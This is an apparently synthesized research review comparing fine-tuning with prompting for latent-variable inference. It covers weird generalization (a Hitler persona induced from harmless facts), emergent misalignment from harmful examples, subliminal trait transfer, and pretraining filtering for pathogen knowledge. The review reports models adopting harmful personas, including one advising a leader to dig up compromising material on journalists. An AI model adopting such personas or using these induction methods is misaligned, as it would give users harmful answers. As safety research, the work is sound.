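Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, none of which is harmful or identifies him on its own. The fine-tuned model took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned, giving harmful or malicious answers on many other subjects. The researchers use the term "weird generalization" for cases like this, where training on a narrow set of examples changes a model's behaviour far outside that set. They count the Hitler result as out-of-context reasoning.

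Fine-tuning can also produce this effect without biographical facts. After fine-tuning on 208 examples with outdated bird names, GPT-4.1 behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century. It said the United States had 38 states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Fine-tuning on the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia made the model act as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. When the researchers trained it to name only Israeli dishes, it began to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

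### The same facts in a prompt

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, tested whether prompting does the same. Their report is a post on the forum LessWrong, not a peer-reviewed paper. They prompted GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with increasing numbers of the Hitler facts.

The researchers measured the model's identity and alignment, asking each question in a separate conversation. For identity, they asked for its name, birth year, birth town, and parents' names. For alignment, they asked five questions unrelated to the facts, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world and what it thought about gender roles. They asked every question 20 times for each number of facts. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the alignment answers from 0 to 100.

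As facts were added to its prompt, Llama switched abruptly to answering as Hitler, doing so about half the time with six facts and nearly always with 15. GPT-4.1's rate rose similarly but levelled off at around 90%. Qwen3 Next 80B and GPT-OSS 120B needed more facts than Llama did.

Llama's alignment score on the five main questions fell from about 92 to about 53 as its identity changed. The post also reports a score of only 20 to 30 for Llama with 32 facts, and doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4.1's score fell only to between 70 and 80.

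The size of this fall depends on the questions. On a wider set of 38 questions, Llama's average score fell from about 91 to about 74. A Hitler persona hardly changes the answers to many of the added questions, especially those about AI and society. The five main questions ask for opinions, wishes and favourite historical figures, so the answers are unusually likely to reveal a persona.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the 90 facts alone. It identified as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes through the data and 99% after five. The prompted model's 90% lies between these figures, so neither fine-tuning nor prompting had a clear advantage on the identity questions. The two methods' data were much more closely matched here than in the 2024 experiment.

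A longer paper by Kim, Berczi and Ududec extends the prompt test to nine personas and thirteen models. According to its abstract, models answered as the described person at least half the time after 3 to 10 facts. Harmless personas produced almost no misalignment even when the models fully adopted them, while harmful ones produced misaligned answers up to 80% of the time. This rules out one explanation of the original result, that filling a prompt with first-person biography damages a model's alignment whoever the person is.

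Other researchers got weaker results with the same method. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black gave Llama 3.3 70B facts about 15 historical personas. On average, it adopted the identity 10% of the time with six facts, 25% with ten and 50% with 32. It adopted some famous identities 80% to 100% of the time and some obscure ones never. Five of the 15 personas were types, such as a Renaissance adviser, with no real name for the model to infer. The six-fact figure therefore applies only to Hitler and Llama, and someone testing a less famous person will probably need more facts or see no change.

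### Bird names, cities and dishes

Berczi and colleagues also tried the datasets that contain no biography, with up to 90 examples in the prompt. All three failed.

| Examples | After fine-tuning | In the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts that fit Hitler | Hitler persona and broad misalignment | Hitler persona about half the time with six facts (Llama) |
| Outdated bird names | Answers as if in the nineteenth century | Essentially no shift |
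| German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia | Answers as if in Germany in the 1920s to 1940s | Essentially no shift |
| Israeli dishes | Partisan pro-Israel answers on politics | Essentially no shift |

Prompting reproduced the result for one of these four datasets. The post describes the failures only briefly, but they deserve as much attention as its main finding. Anyone who tested the bird names in a prompt before training on them would have seen nothing unusual, yet the fine-tuned model would still have talked as if the telegraph were new.

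The fine-tuned model saw each of its 208 bird examples three times, while the prompted model saw at most 90 examples. A fairer test would be easy to run, since 208 one-line exchanges take up only a few thousand tokens. But the missing examples probably don't explain the failure. All 90 answers use an outdated name, and a modern assistant would almost never give even a few such answers in a row.

Prompting did work to a degree for another set of real people. With 32 examples, facts about Lincoln, Washington and Franklin Roosevelt led to answers consistent with those presidents 40% to 60% of the time. Whether prompting works seems to depend on whether the data describe a known individual or only hint at a time or a political outlook.

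### The Bayesian explanation and its difficulty

Berczi and colleagues explain the sudden change of identity with Bayes' rule. The model starts with a low probability that it should speak as Hitler and a high one that it should speak as an AI assistant. Each fact multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two. In logarithms, the contributions add up:

log odds after k facts = log prior odds + Σᵢ log [p(factᵢ | Hitler) / p(factᵢ | assistant)].

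To see why this gives a sharp threshold, suppose the prior odds of Hitler to the assistant are one to a million, and Hitler would be ten times as likely as the assistant to state each fact. After four facts, the odds are one to a hundred, so the model would answer as Hitler about 1% of the time. After six facts, the odds are even, and after eight, the model would answer as Hitler about 99% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, but they produce an S-shaped curve similar to the one the researchers measured.

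The S-shape alone is weak support, since many other processes also have a threshold. The explanation has to do more work when it is applied to the bird names. There the model has three options to weigh. It can remain a modern assistant, it can speak as someone from the nineteenth century on every subject (the broad persona), or it can use old names for birds and otherwise behave normally (the narrow rule). The examples practically exclude the first. The other two predict the examples equally well, so the evidence cancels out:

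p(broad | D) / p(narrow | D) = p(broad) / p(narrow).

Adding more bird names doesn't change this ratio. The model's behavior on other subjects depends entirely on which of the two it assigned a higher probability beforehand.

This partly explains why biographical facts in a prompt bring out a persona and bird names don't. The Hitler facts cover music, family, daily habits and birthplace. A narrow rule for these facts would be a long list of unrelated exceptions, whereas one persona accounts for them all. Every question in the bird dataset is a request to name a bird species, so the narrow rule is short. On this reading, a prompt that mixed old bird names with old place names, old units and old medical terms should be more likely to bring out a nineteenth-century persona than one with bird names alone.

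Berczi and colleagues explain the failures somewhat differently. They propose that prompting needs a coherent persona that is well represented in the pretraining data, and that cities, dishes and bird names are less likely to correspond to one. This fits the results for famous and obscure figures in the test by Sturgeon and colleagues, but it fits the bird results badly. Betley and colleagues explain their fine-tuning result by noting that GPT-4.1's pretraining data probably included many texts by nineteenth-century speakers and none by people who sound nineteenth-century only when asked about birds. If that is right, the broad persona was well represented, so prompting should have produced it too.

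The larger difficulty is that fine-tuning succeeded on the same data. Berczi and colleagues postulate that fine-tuning and prompting both act on the same underlying belief about which persona to adopt. If the two methods also shared a prior and drew the same evidence from each example, they would have to roughly agree on the birds. They disagreed, so the belief, the prior or the evidence must differ between the methods.

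Fine-tuning and prompting may differ in how strongly their priors favour the narrow rule over the broad persona. Betley and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may penalise the narrow rule because it requires a more complex change to the model. They cite experiments on bad medical advice in which models misaligned only about medicine needed larger weight changes than broadly misaligned ones to fit the training data equally well. Prompting changes no weights, so it has no direct equivalent of this penalty. Users who put examples in a prompt also normally want the model to continue the pattern only on similar questions. A prompted model might therefore favour the narrow rule even when fine-tuning on the same data pushes a model towards the broad persona.

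Nobody used the Bayesian account to predict the failures, and Betley and colleagues stress that explaining results afterwards is different from forecasting them. With separate priors for fine-tuning and prompting, the account can fit almost any combination of success and failure. Someone could test it by measuring the priors independently and then predicting which datasets would shift a prompted model.

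One further experiment supports the idea that fine-tuning and prompting influence the same thing. Berczi and colleagues took the GPT-4.1 copies they had fine-tuned on the Hitler facts and added ordinary assistant answers to the prompt, such as a reply that an AI has no body and so doesn't wear glasses. After two passes of fine-tuning, these examples restored 68% of the lost alignment, but after five passes they restored only 14%. If more training leaves a stronger prior for the prompt to overcome, that would explain the drop. But the drop could also occur if the examples simply set a pattern to imitate, which becomes harder to impose on a more heavily trained model.

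### Is the prompted model only playing a role?

A reader of the post tried a version of the experiment. With 15 facts in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B often wrote that the user seemed to be piecing together someone's profile, or described the views such a person would probably hold given his time and country, instead of answering as Hitler. The reader concluded that the model might be following an implicit instruction to play a part, which would make the result much less surprising.

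The researchers largely agreed and had seen similar replies. They described persona induction by prompting as mostly role-play, in which the model works out that the user wants it to take on a character and then infers which one. But they said the prompted model still adopts the persona, and often its characteristic behaviour, as a fine-tuned model does. They suggested that the difference may be whether the model treats the persona as a part it is playing, and early experiments indicated that models adopt personas more deeply after fine-tuning. In some prompted replies, however, they found no sign that the model treated the persona as an imitation.

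The objection matters less for whether the model inferred the latent variable. A model that plays Hitler after reading facts that never name him has still inferred it, and even the reader's failed attempts placed the speaker in Germany or Austria in the right period. But if the alignment score fell because the model was performing for the user, the drop may not resemble the effect that training on the same facts would have on a model's behaviour.

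*Personascope* (2026), a follow-up by most of the same researchers, directly compared the depth of personas. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, either with 32 examples in the prompt or by fine-tuning. Both versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the prompted version refused to help, while the fine-tuned version advised finding compromising material to use against them.

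The researchers combined many such questions into two scores from 0 to 1. One measures how firmly the model holds to the identity, for instance when the user asks it to step out of character. The prompted model scored 0.48 and the fine-tuned one 0.72. The other measures how much more harmful the persona makes its behaviour, and the prompted model scored 0.09 and the fine-tuned one 0.41. The gap in behaviour was wider than the gap in identity. Sampling error doesn't explain a difference of this size, but the researchers didn't measure how much the result would vary if they repeated the fine-tuning.

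When a two-sentence system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) told GPT-4.1 to be Voldemort and answer in character, it scored 0.99 for identity and 0.64 for harmful behaviour, well above the fine-tuned model. The single sentence "You are Lord Voldemort" gave 0.85 and 0.18. So a prompt can produce behaviour at least as extreme as fine-tuning does. The examples scored lower than fine-tuning because, unlike the words "in character", they did not make clear whether the model should act on the character's values.

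Sturgeon and colleagues looked for a difference inside the model by training probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations and estimate whether it represents a statement as true or false. They tested claims that the historical person would have believed but that are now known to be wrong, such as Darwin's probable belief that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. Facts in the prompt led the model to speak as the person but barely changed how it represented these claims.

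Ordinary fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers did little more. On a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, it raised the scores of the old beliefs by only 0.05, and the model defended them just 14% of the time when challenged. By this measure, the fine-tuned model was playing a role too. In a model that the researchers had fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned, scores for false claims about historical atrocities and their perpetrators rose by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't guarantee a deep persona, because the depth depends on what the training data contain. Sturgeon and colleagues didn't fine-tune a model on the scattered facts alone, so their results don't show how deep the original Hitler persona went.

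### Harmful answers as examples or as documents

Research on weird generalization grew out of work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misaligned on unrelated subjects. The training data for emergent misalignment shows the bad behaviour openly, so the model only has to extend a pattern to new subjects. This takes less inference than working out a persona from harmless biographical facts.

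Prompts can also cause emergent misalignment (Afonin and colleagues, 2026). In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined which features of a prompt cause it. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers to questions about money or extreme sports. One version of the prompt presented the answers as earlier responses in a series, with a space left for the next. The other presented the same text as documents to consult. The researchers then asked the model 64 questions on a range of mostly unrelated subjects.

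Gemini's misalignment depended less on having read the harmful answers than on whether the prompt presented them as behaviour to continue. The model was misaligned about 30% of the time when the answers appeared as earlier responses, but less than 1% of the time when they appeared as documents. The difference persisted when the researchers dropped every question that touched on money, physical risk, medicine or crime. Adding an instruction to continue the style of the text raised the rate for documents from 0% to 68%.

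This may also explain why the sceptical reader got such different replies from Llama. That reader listed the facts in a single user message, which resembles a document about somebody. Kim and colleagues presented them as ordinary conversation turns, so the model appeared to have given the answers itself. A developer who pastes suspect training data into a prompt as a document could see no effect, then see a strong one after reformatting the same data as conversation turns.

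The effect also varied between models. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller difference of about 11 percentage points with the financial advice, and several other recent models showed none.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned four models on insecure code and found that misalignment was strongest on questions whose internal representation lay close to that of the training data. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75. With eight examples of malicious answers in the prompt, the correlation averaged +0.43 and ranged from about zero to +0.77 between models. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona.

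The experiment is a flawed comparison of fine-tuning and prompting because the prompted models saw a handful of openly malicious answers to general questions instead of the insecure code. There was therefore little reason for their behaviour to depend on how close a question was to code. The result does show that two models can be misaligned to a broadly similar degree and still differ in where the misalignment appears. Testing whether that difference comes from the training method or the prompt would require putting the insecure code itself in the prompt.

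### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is an extreme case, because the training data contain no evidence of the latent variable that a person could recognise. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment, which Cloud and colleagues devised. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model only on those numbers, and it sometimes begins to name cats as its favourite animal. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found that it depends heavily on the model. It was much larger in Qwen than in Gemma, and essentially absent in Ministral.

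The matching control is to put the same numbers in the student's prompt. If the numbers carry a faint statistical trace of the trait that a model can read, a long enough prompt might reveal it. If the trait is transmitted through the particular way that training changes the weights, the prompted model should not show it, however many numbers the prompt contains. The fine-tuning results alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the claim that the effect is an artifact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, favours the second. Prompting involves no such training, so under that explanation it would not reveal the trait before fine-tuning.

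## Why the two routes give different answers

Chlon and Huang express the distinction between losing evidence and failing to use it as an equation that applies to both fine-tuning and prompting. The equation helps locate a failure, but explaining the failure requires an account of what the model computes, and no single account fits every experiment.

### Information stored and information used

Chlon and Huang call whatever the documents leave behind in the model its memory. A fine-tuned model's memory is its new weights. A prompted model's memory is its cache, the intermediate results it keeps for every token in the prompt. If a model gives the right answer a probability p, the answer costs it −log₂ p bits. The gain from the documents is the average reduction in this cost, and it has three parts:

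gain = bits stored + prior repair − decoding loss.

The bits stored are the information about the answer that an ideal reader with unlimited time could get from the memory. Prior repair is the improvement from correcting the model's initial preference for some answers over others. Even a prompt with no evidence about the question can provide this improvement, and Chlon and Huang use this to explain why examples with random labels still help prompted models. The decoding loss is how far the model's answer falls short of the best one its memory allows.

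Suppose we ask a model which side a biased coin favours. The coin lands on that side 70% of the time, and heads and tails are equally likely to be the favoured side. Before seeing any flips, the model assigns "heads" a probability of 80%, so its log loss on the right answer is 0.32 bits if the coin favours heads and 2.32 bits if it favours tails, or 1.32 bits on average. After 200 flips, an ideal reasoner would be practically certain of the answer, and its loss would be close to zero. The average loss can therefore fall by at most 1.32 bits, with 1 bit from learning the side and 0.32 from correcting the initial preference.

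Now suppose the prompted model has all 200 flips in its cache but assigns only 60% probability to the correct side. Suppose also that the fine-tuned model's weights keep only a hint, which indicates the correct side 90% of the time, but the model uses this hint perfectly.

| | Bits stored | Prior repair | Decoding loss | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted model | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
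| Fine-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.85 |

The fine-tuned model gains more, although it has kept only about half the information.

The cache keeps all of a prompt that fits in the context window. If such a prompt contains enough evidence to answer a question and the model still gets it wrong, the failure is a decoding loss. In the 2024 experiment, two hundred documents contained enough evidence to answer nearly every question, so GPT-3.5's failures with prompts of that length were mostly decoding losses.

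If both models get the same documents, the fine-tuned model's lead therefore also can't exceed the prompted model's decoding loss. In the example, the lead is 0.27 bits and the decoding loss is 0.74 bits. Chlon and Huang use this limit to estimate a minimum decoding loss for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After training on four passages that also fitted in its prompt, the fine-tuned version led by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token on new passages, so the prompted version's decoding loss was at least that large. They attribute the lead to prior repair that the prompted version failed to make, so the result doesn't show that the prompted version missed a hidden value.

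The same calculation isn't possible for the 2024 results, because the fine-tuned models had far more documents than the prompted one. The prompted model's scores do give a rough minimum loss for parities. It gave the right answer an average probability of about 60%, and its average loss can't be lower than the loss at that probability, which is 0.74 bits. The actual loss could be much larger, because a few confident wrong answers would raise it a lot without changing the average probability much.

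The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, but the equation follows from a few lines of algebra that readers can check. A more serious limitation is that the definition of decoding loss ignores how hard the decoding is. By this definition, a prompt with eight independent parity equations stores the value of every variable, even though someone still has to solve the equations.

### One pass through a fixed number of layers

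A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each layer can combine information from many tokens at once, but it can only build on the results of the layer below. A longer prompt therefore gives the model more to process but no additional steps to process it. Chain of thought adds steps, because each token the model writes is fed back in for the next pass through the layers.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that a transformer that answers after a constant number of passes, without a chain of thought, can't be more accurate than the best shallow circuit for the task. A shallow circuit is one whose number of successive steps doesn't grow with the length of the input.

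In one experiment, small transformers had to combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects into a single rearrangement. Models trained to write down the running result solved sequences of every length tested, from 8 to 128, but erasing the written steps reduced their accuracy to chance. Models trained without written steps did well only on short sequences, though those with more layers did well on longer ones.

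Fine-tuning also takes many steps, but they happen during training. GPT-3.5 went through 500 weight updates on parities and 1,500 on mixtures of functions, each starting from the weights the previous one left. The fine-tuned model still answers in a single pass, but by then it may only need to look up a value.

A simplified learner shows how training could solve the parity task gradually. Suppose it keeps a separate probability pᵢ that each variable equals 1, and write mᵢ = 1 − 2pᵢ, which is 0 when the learner has no idea and 1 or −1 when it is certain. For a sum of different variables, the corresponding quantity is the product

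m = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ.

A small change in m₁ changes this product by an amount proportional to m₂ × … × mₖ. If the learner knows nothing about one of the other variables, that amount is zero, and the document has no effect on m₁. So at first, the learner can learn only from documents in which repeated variables cancel and leave a single one. About 6% of the documents are like this, or roughly 1,900 in the training file and four in every batch of 64. Once it has learned some values from these, it can also learn from documents that combine a known variable with an unknown one. The learner makes the same substitutions as a person solving the equations, but spread over many updates. This is only a sketch, and GPT-3.5 may have learned the values differently.

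The limit on depth doesn't make the task impossible for a prompted model. A shallow circuit could check all 256 combinations of the eight binary variables against every document at once and keep the one that fits. The proof by He and colleagues applies once problems are too large for the model, and eight variables may be too few for that. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) attributes the difficulty of parities partly to Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve such equations. This method removes one variable at a time, and the paper describes it as impossible to run in parallel. With eight variables, checking every combination avoids this problem. GPT-3.5 probably failed because its training had never produced a circuit for the task, rather than because no such circuit could exist.

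An experiment in the same paper fits this explanation. The inputs had ten bits, and the answer was the parity of two of them. Transformers trained to learn such rules from examples in the prompt did no better than chance, even though there are only 45 possible pairs. A simple feedforward network trained by gradient descent on the same number of examples was almost perfectly accurate. The transformers' training had stalled after a few iterations, for reasons the paper leaves open.

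In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, transformers did learn parities from the prompt when every example included intermediate steps. Those steps also give evidence about which bits matter, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of extra computation.

The depth limit explains the coin results even less well. Counting heads takes very little depth, since one layer of the circuits that He and colleagues analyse can count. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) also reports that transformers trained on linear functions could learn new ones from a prompt about as accurately as least squares, the optimal method for that problem. A model can therefore combine evidence from many examples in one pass if training has prepared it to.

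### Attaching a name to a concept the model already has

Before fine-tuning, the name City 50337 has no particular connection with Paris. But the model can already use its internal representation of Paris to answer questions about distances, countries and typical dishes. Fine-tuning may only need to connect the new name to this representation.

One training document gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. Changing the weights to memorise this distance would make the answer more probable, but it wouldn't help with the other documents. Making the representation of City 50337 act more like that of Paris would also make the answer more probable, and it would improve the predicted distances to Santiago, Kinshasa and every other known city. Weight changes that help with all the documents accumulate, while those that help with only one partly cancel out.

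Suppose each document changes the representation by 1 unit in its own random direction and by 0.05 units in a direction all the documents share. After 100 documents, the shared changes add up to 5 units and the random ones to about 10, because the total of the random changes grows only with the square root of their number. After 5,000 documents, the totals are 250 and about 71. The numbers are invented, but they show how a signal too weak to notice in any one document could come to dominate. The model could then answer questions about food without having trained on them.

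Wang and colleagues tested a version of this idea in Gemma 3 12B. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the activations in one layer. For the city and function tasks, they added it only at the tokens of the unfamiliar name. The model could then answer questions about the hidden value at least as well as it could after fine-tuning with adapters. Because its weights had not changed, the model must have already been able to use the information that the vector supplied.

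Subtracting the activations for "City 12345" from those for "London" is an obvious way to build such a vector, and it worked in early layers. But the vectors that training produced pointed in very different directions from this one, and they also differed considerably between training runs on the same function. Apparently, many different changes can have the same effect in later layers. Wang and colleagues describe their own explanation as a fuzzy hypothesis.

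If fine-tuning mainly changes how a model represents a name, the failure on reversed facts is easier to understand. The question "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" doesn't contain the name Daphne Barrington, so a change that takes effect at her name isn't triggered. A prompted model has both the title and the name in its context and can use one to find the other. However, Wang and colleagues didn't test invented celebrities, and a model has no existing concept of Barrington to connect her name to.

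For personas, a change that applies everywhere may matter more than one tied to a name. Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one. The adapters pushed the activations in nearly the same direction at almost every token they examined, even in text about the Battle of Trafalgar. In the version trained to be safe, this direction was associated with words such as "lowering" and "cautious". Nobody has tested this on the bird data, but if training on old bird names has a similar effect, it would also change answers about telegraphs, while a prompted model could limit the pattern to questions that resemble its examples.

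There is also a mathematical reason to expect fine-tuning to favour shared changes. Huang and colleagues study the matrix that determines what an attention layer passes on. They show that gradient descent tends towards solutions where this matrix has a small nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. A small nuclear norm usually means that the matrix represents many facts with a few shared patterns, so the model links concepts that occur together. Their analysis concerns deduction, so it applies only loosely to estimating a coin's bias. Prompting leaves the matrix unchanged and has no direct equivalent of this tendency.

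### Was the value learned during training?

A fine-tuned model could give the right answer without having worked out the latent variable in training. It might have memorised some of the documents, then recalled them and inferred the value only when asked. Treutlein and colleagues argue that the poor prompting results make this unlikely. The prompted model couldn't infer the value in one pass even with the documents in its prompt, and a model that had to recall them first would have a harder task.

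The argument has a gap, because weights may hold far more than 200 examples. In the function task, for example, the fine-tuned models could have memorised a fuller table than any prompt contained. The argument holds up fairly well for cities and parities, because 200 documents already determine the answers there, and a model that recalled thousands more would still have to solve the equations.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart with coins, because a model that memorized how often each document occurred would in effect have memorized the coin's bias.

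The argument is weakest for functions. Prompted GPT-3.5 beat its baseline on these questions, so it could infer something from examples in one pass and might have inferred more from a complete table. The steering vectors provide better evidence here. A vector might have room for a small table of inputs and outputs, but the unchanged layers would need some way to read it as a table. More plausibly, the vector activates a function the model had already learned. However, this evidence comes from Gemma, and GPT-3.5 may have learned differently.

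Fine-tuning might also have improved the model's ability to draw inferences from what it remembers. The prompted model hadn't had this training, so its failure doesn't show that the fine-tuned model would fail at the same inference. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, found a similar effect in a two-layer transformer. The model had learned eight facts about each of 256 subjects, but it couldn't tell from examples in a prompt which kind of fact to recall. The task was like completing "Parthenon" after seeing "Niagara Falls, Canada" and "Colosseum, Italy". Fine-tuning on half the subjects taught the model to do this for the other half as well, without teaching it any new facts about them.

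A similar test could help explain the 2024 result. Researchers could fine-tune a model on some hidden cities, then put documents about a new hidden city in its prompt. If the model could name the new city, inference at question time would become more plausible. For now, it seems more likely that the models learned the values of named variables during training, though the prompting results are only part of the evidence for this.

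### What a prompted model might be computing

According to the Bayesian theory of in-context learning, a prompted model infers the hidden concept behind its examples. This theory doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 barely responded to 200 informative documents.

A second theory treats in-context learning as gradient descent carried out by the attention layers. A simple case shows the connection. Take a model that predicts y as w·x, starts with w = 0 and makes one update of size η to reduce the squared error on the examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). Its weights become

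w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ,

so its prediction for a new input x is

w·x = η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

The second formula also describes a simple form of attention, in which the model compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up the earlier outputs, counting closer matches more. One attention layer can therefore have the same effect as one step of training on the examples, without changing any stored weights.

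Fine-tuning and prompting on equal data give different results, which suggests that the two processes are not the same in full-sized models. One reason for the difference is that a prompted model can make only as many such updates as its layers allow. Another is that the updates apply to a small temporary model instead of all its weights. Chlon and Huang add that the cache acts like a weight update that the model recalculates for every question, whereas fine-tuning makes one update that applies to all questions. They also point out that both theories describe simplified models of language or linear regression, so applying either to GPT-3.5 is risky.

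A model can also predict well by comparing a new input with earlier examples, without estimating the latent variable. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, suspected that this shortcut was limiting transformers' performance. They built a version in which one part of the model compressed the examples into a short summary, and another made the prediction using only that summary and the new input.

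The summary usually captured the latent variable, but the predictions were no better than an ordinary transformer's. In the regression tasks, for example, both kinds of model did badly on inputs more spread out than those in training. When the researchers replaced the learned prediction step with the true formula, predictions on unfamiliar inputs improved greatly. Inferring the variable therefore didn't ensure that the model could use it. The transformers were small and trained from scratch, so large language models may have different weaknesses. But *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a language model can represent information from its prompt internally without that information reliably constraining its output.

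Models can also predict well but state the rule poorly. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four openly available models 100 or 200 labelled examples of a hidden rule. Each rule depended on whether certain attributes were low, medium or high, and the researchers checked that the examples left only one possible rule. The models often classified new cases accurately but stated the rule wrongly, usually by including irrelevant attributes or allowing too many levels. Training them to state such rules helped, even with rules that combined the attributes in other ways, but letting them reason before answering didn't reliably help. Stating a latent variable therefore seems to be a skill that these models can lack even when the prompt contains enough evidence and they predict well.

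### Which explanation fits which case

| Case | Better method | Explanation that fits best | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parities | Fine-tuning | Many updates can solve the equations gradually, while the prompted model has one pass | Eight variables may be few enough for one pass |
| Cities and functions | Fine-tuning | Training connects a new name to a known concept | This explains why fine-tuning worked, but not why prompting did worse |
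| Reversed celebrity facts | Prompting | Training works in one direction, while a prompt can be read in either | Fine-tuned models reversed some facts in the hierarchy test |
| Hitler facts | About equal on identity | Both methods can activate a well-known identity | Later tests with Voldemort gave a deeper persona after fine-tuning |
| Old bird names | Only fine-tuning changed the persona | Training can change activations on every subject | Tested on risky choices, not on birds |
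| Dividing line | About equal | One pass can fit a simple linear rule | The prompted model leaned more towards 45° |

The grammar results only partly fit these explanations. The depth limit shouldn't matter much, because checking short pieces of a string takes few steps. Fine-tuning could adapt a model to rare symbols over many passes. That would explain why rare symbols reduced performance only with prompting, but not why some prompted models stopped improving long before their context windows were full.

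None of these explanations fits GPT-3.5's failure when the coin flips were in the prompt. The prompt held enough evidence to answer most of the questions, and using it took few steps and no unfamiliar concepts. Other models respond to flips in their prompts, so the failure can't be a general limitation of transformers.

The results on mixtures of functions are also hard to explain. The mixture had no name, so the fine-tuned models may have linked what they learned to the format of the training documents. That would explain why they predicted the outputs so much better than they named the functions, but the researchers didn't establish it. It is also unclear why longer prompts lowered the prompted model's scores. Chlon and Huang observed a similar effect in a network that reconstructs three-dimensional shapes, where extra data nearly doubled the loss on its predictions about one feature. But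 those data came from parts of the shape that didn't include the feature, whereas every document in the mixture task was relevant.

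## What a prompt test can predict about training

A developer might delete every training document that states one step in making a pathogen but keep ordinary laboratory protocols that hint at it. *Connecting the Dots* opens with this scenario and the question of whether a model could still work out the step by combining hints from many documents. The developer could try to check this before training by putting the remaining documents in an existing model's prompt and asking for the missing step.

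This prompt test uses the original model's answers with the documents in its prompt, p(answer | D, Q; θ₀), to predict the model's answers after training on those documents, p(answer | Q; θ(D)). The prediction depends on prompting and training having similar effects. Questioning the trained model measures what it learned without that assumption, though the measurement can also go wrong, for instance if the model refuses to answer.

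A developer filtering a pretraining corpus hasn't yet trained the model it wants to protect, so another model has to read the documents. That model probably learned from unfiltered text and may already know the step. The 2024 tasks avoided this problem by using arbitrary names, since no model could know in advance what City 50337 was.

The simplest control is to ask the same question without the documents. As a more careful version, Chlon and Huang suggest deleting the relevant documents from the prompt, rerunning the model, and comparing the effect with that of deleting similar but irrelevant ones. A related calculation uses the probability of a claim with and without its supporting passage. With two language models, it separated sufficient from insufficient evidence with an AUC of 0.91. But if the model can already state the fact without the documents, deleting them will change little,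 and the test won't show what a model that can't state it would learn from them.

### What filtering achieves

Filtering pretraining data can keep stated facts out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from biology papers, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They tested the models on fairly harmless biology that stands in for knowledge of biological weapons. When the questions didn't show the answer options, the filtered models scored around chance, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards did.

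The experiment has some bearing on inference from implicit evidence, though it wasn't designed to test it. If the models had easily pieced the answers together from the remaining documents, they would have scored above chance. But the filter was designed to err towards removing too much, so it may have left few hints. The models were also small and trained only until the unfiltered one got about half of a standard set of multiple-choice questions right. A stronger model might still infer a fact that a narrower filter had removed.

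O'Brien and colleagues also gave the filtered models the abstract of a paper that contained the answer, and the models then did well. Training had taught them little about the subject, but they could use a fact stated in the prompt. The researchers note that a model with a search tool may add little danger in such cases, because a person could run the same search. This argument is weaker when the evidence only implies the answer. A person could find the laboratory protocols by searching, but not the conclusion that follows from them, so a model that drew the conclusion would give real help.

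### Four possible outcomes

This table sorts the experiments by whether prompting and fine-tuning each worked. A method counts as working if the model did clearly better than its baseline or visibly took on the persona.

| | Fine-tuning worked | Fine-tuning failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Prompting worked** | **Agreement:** Hitler's and Voldemort's identities, simple functions, mixtures of functions, grammars (most models), the dividing line, syllogisms | **False alarm:** reversed celebrity facts |
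| **Prompting failed** | **Missed warning:** parities, cities, which side a coin favours, old bird names, German city names, Israeli dishes | **Agreement:** telling a fair coin from a biased one (GPT-3.5) |

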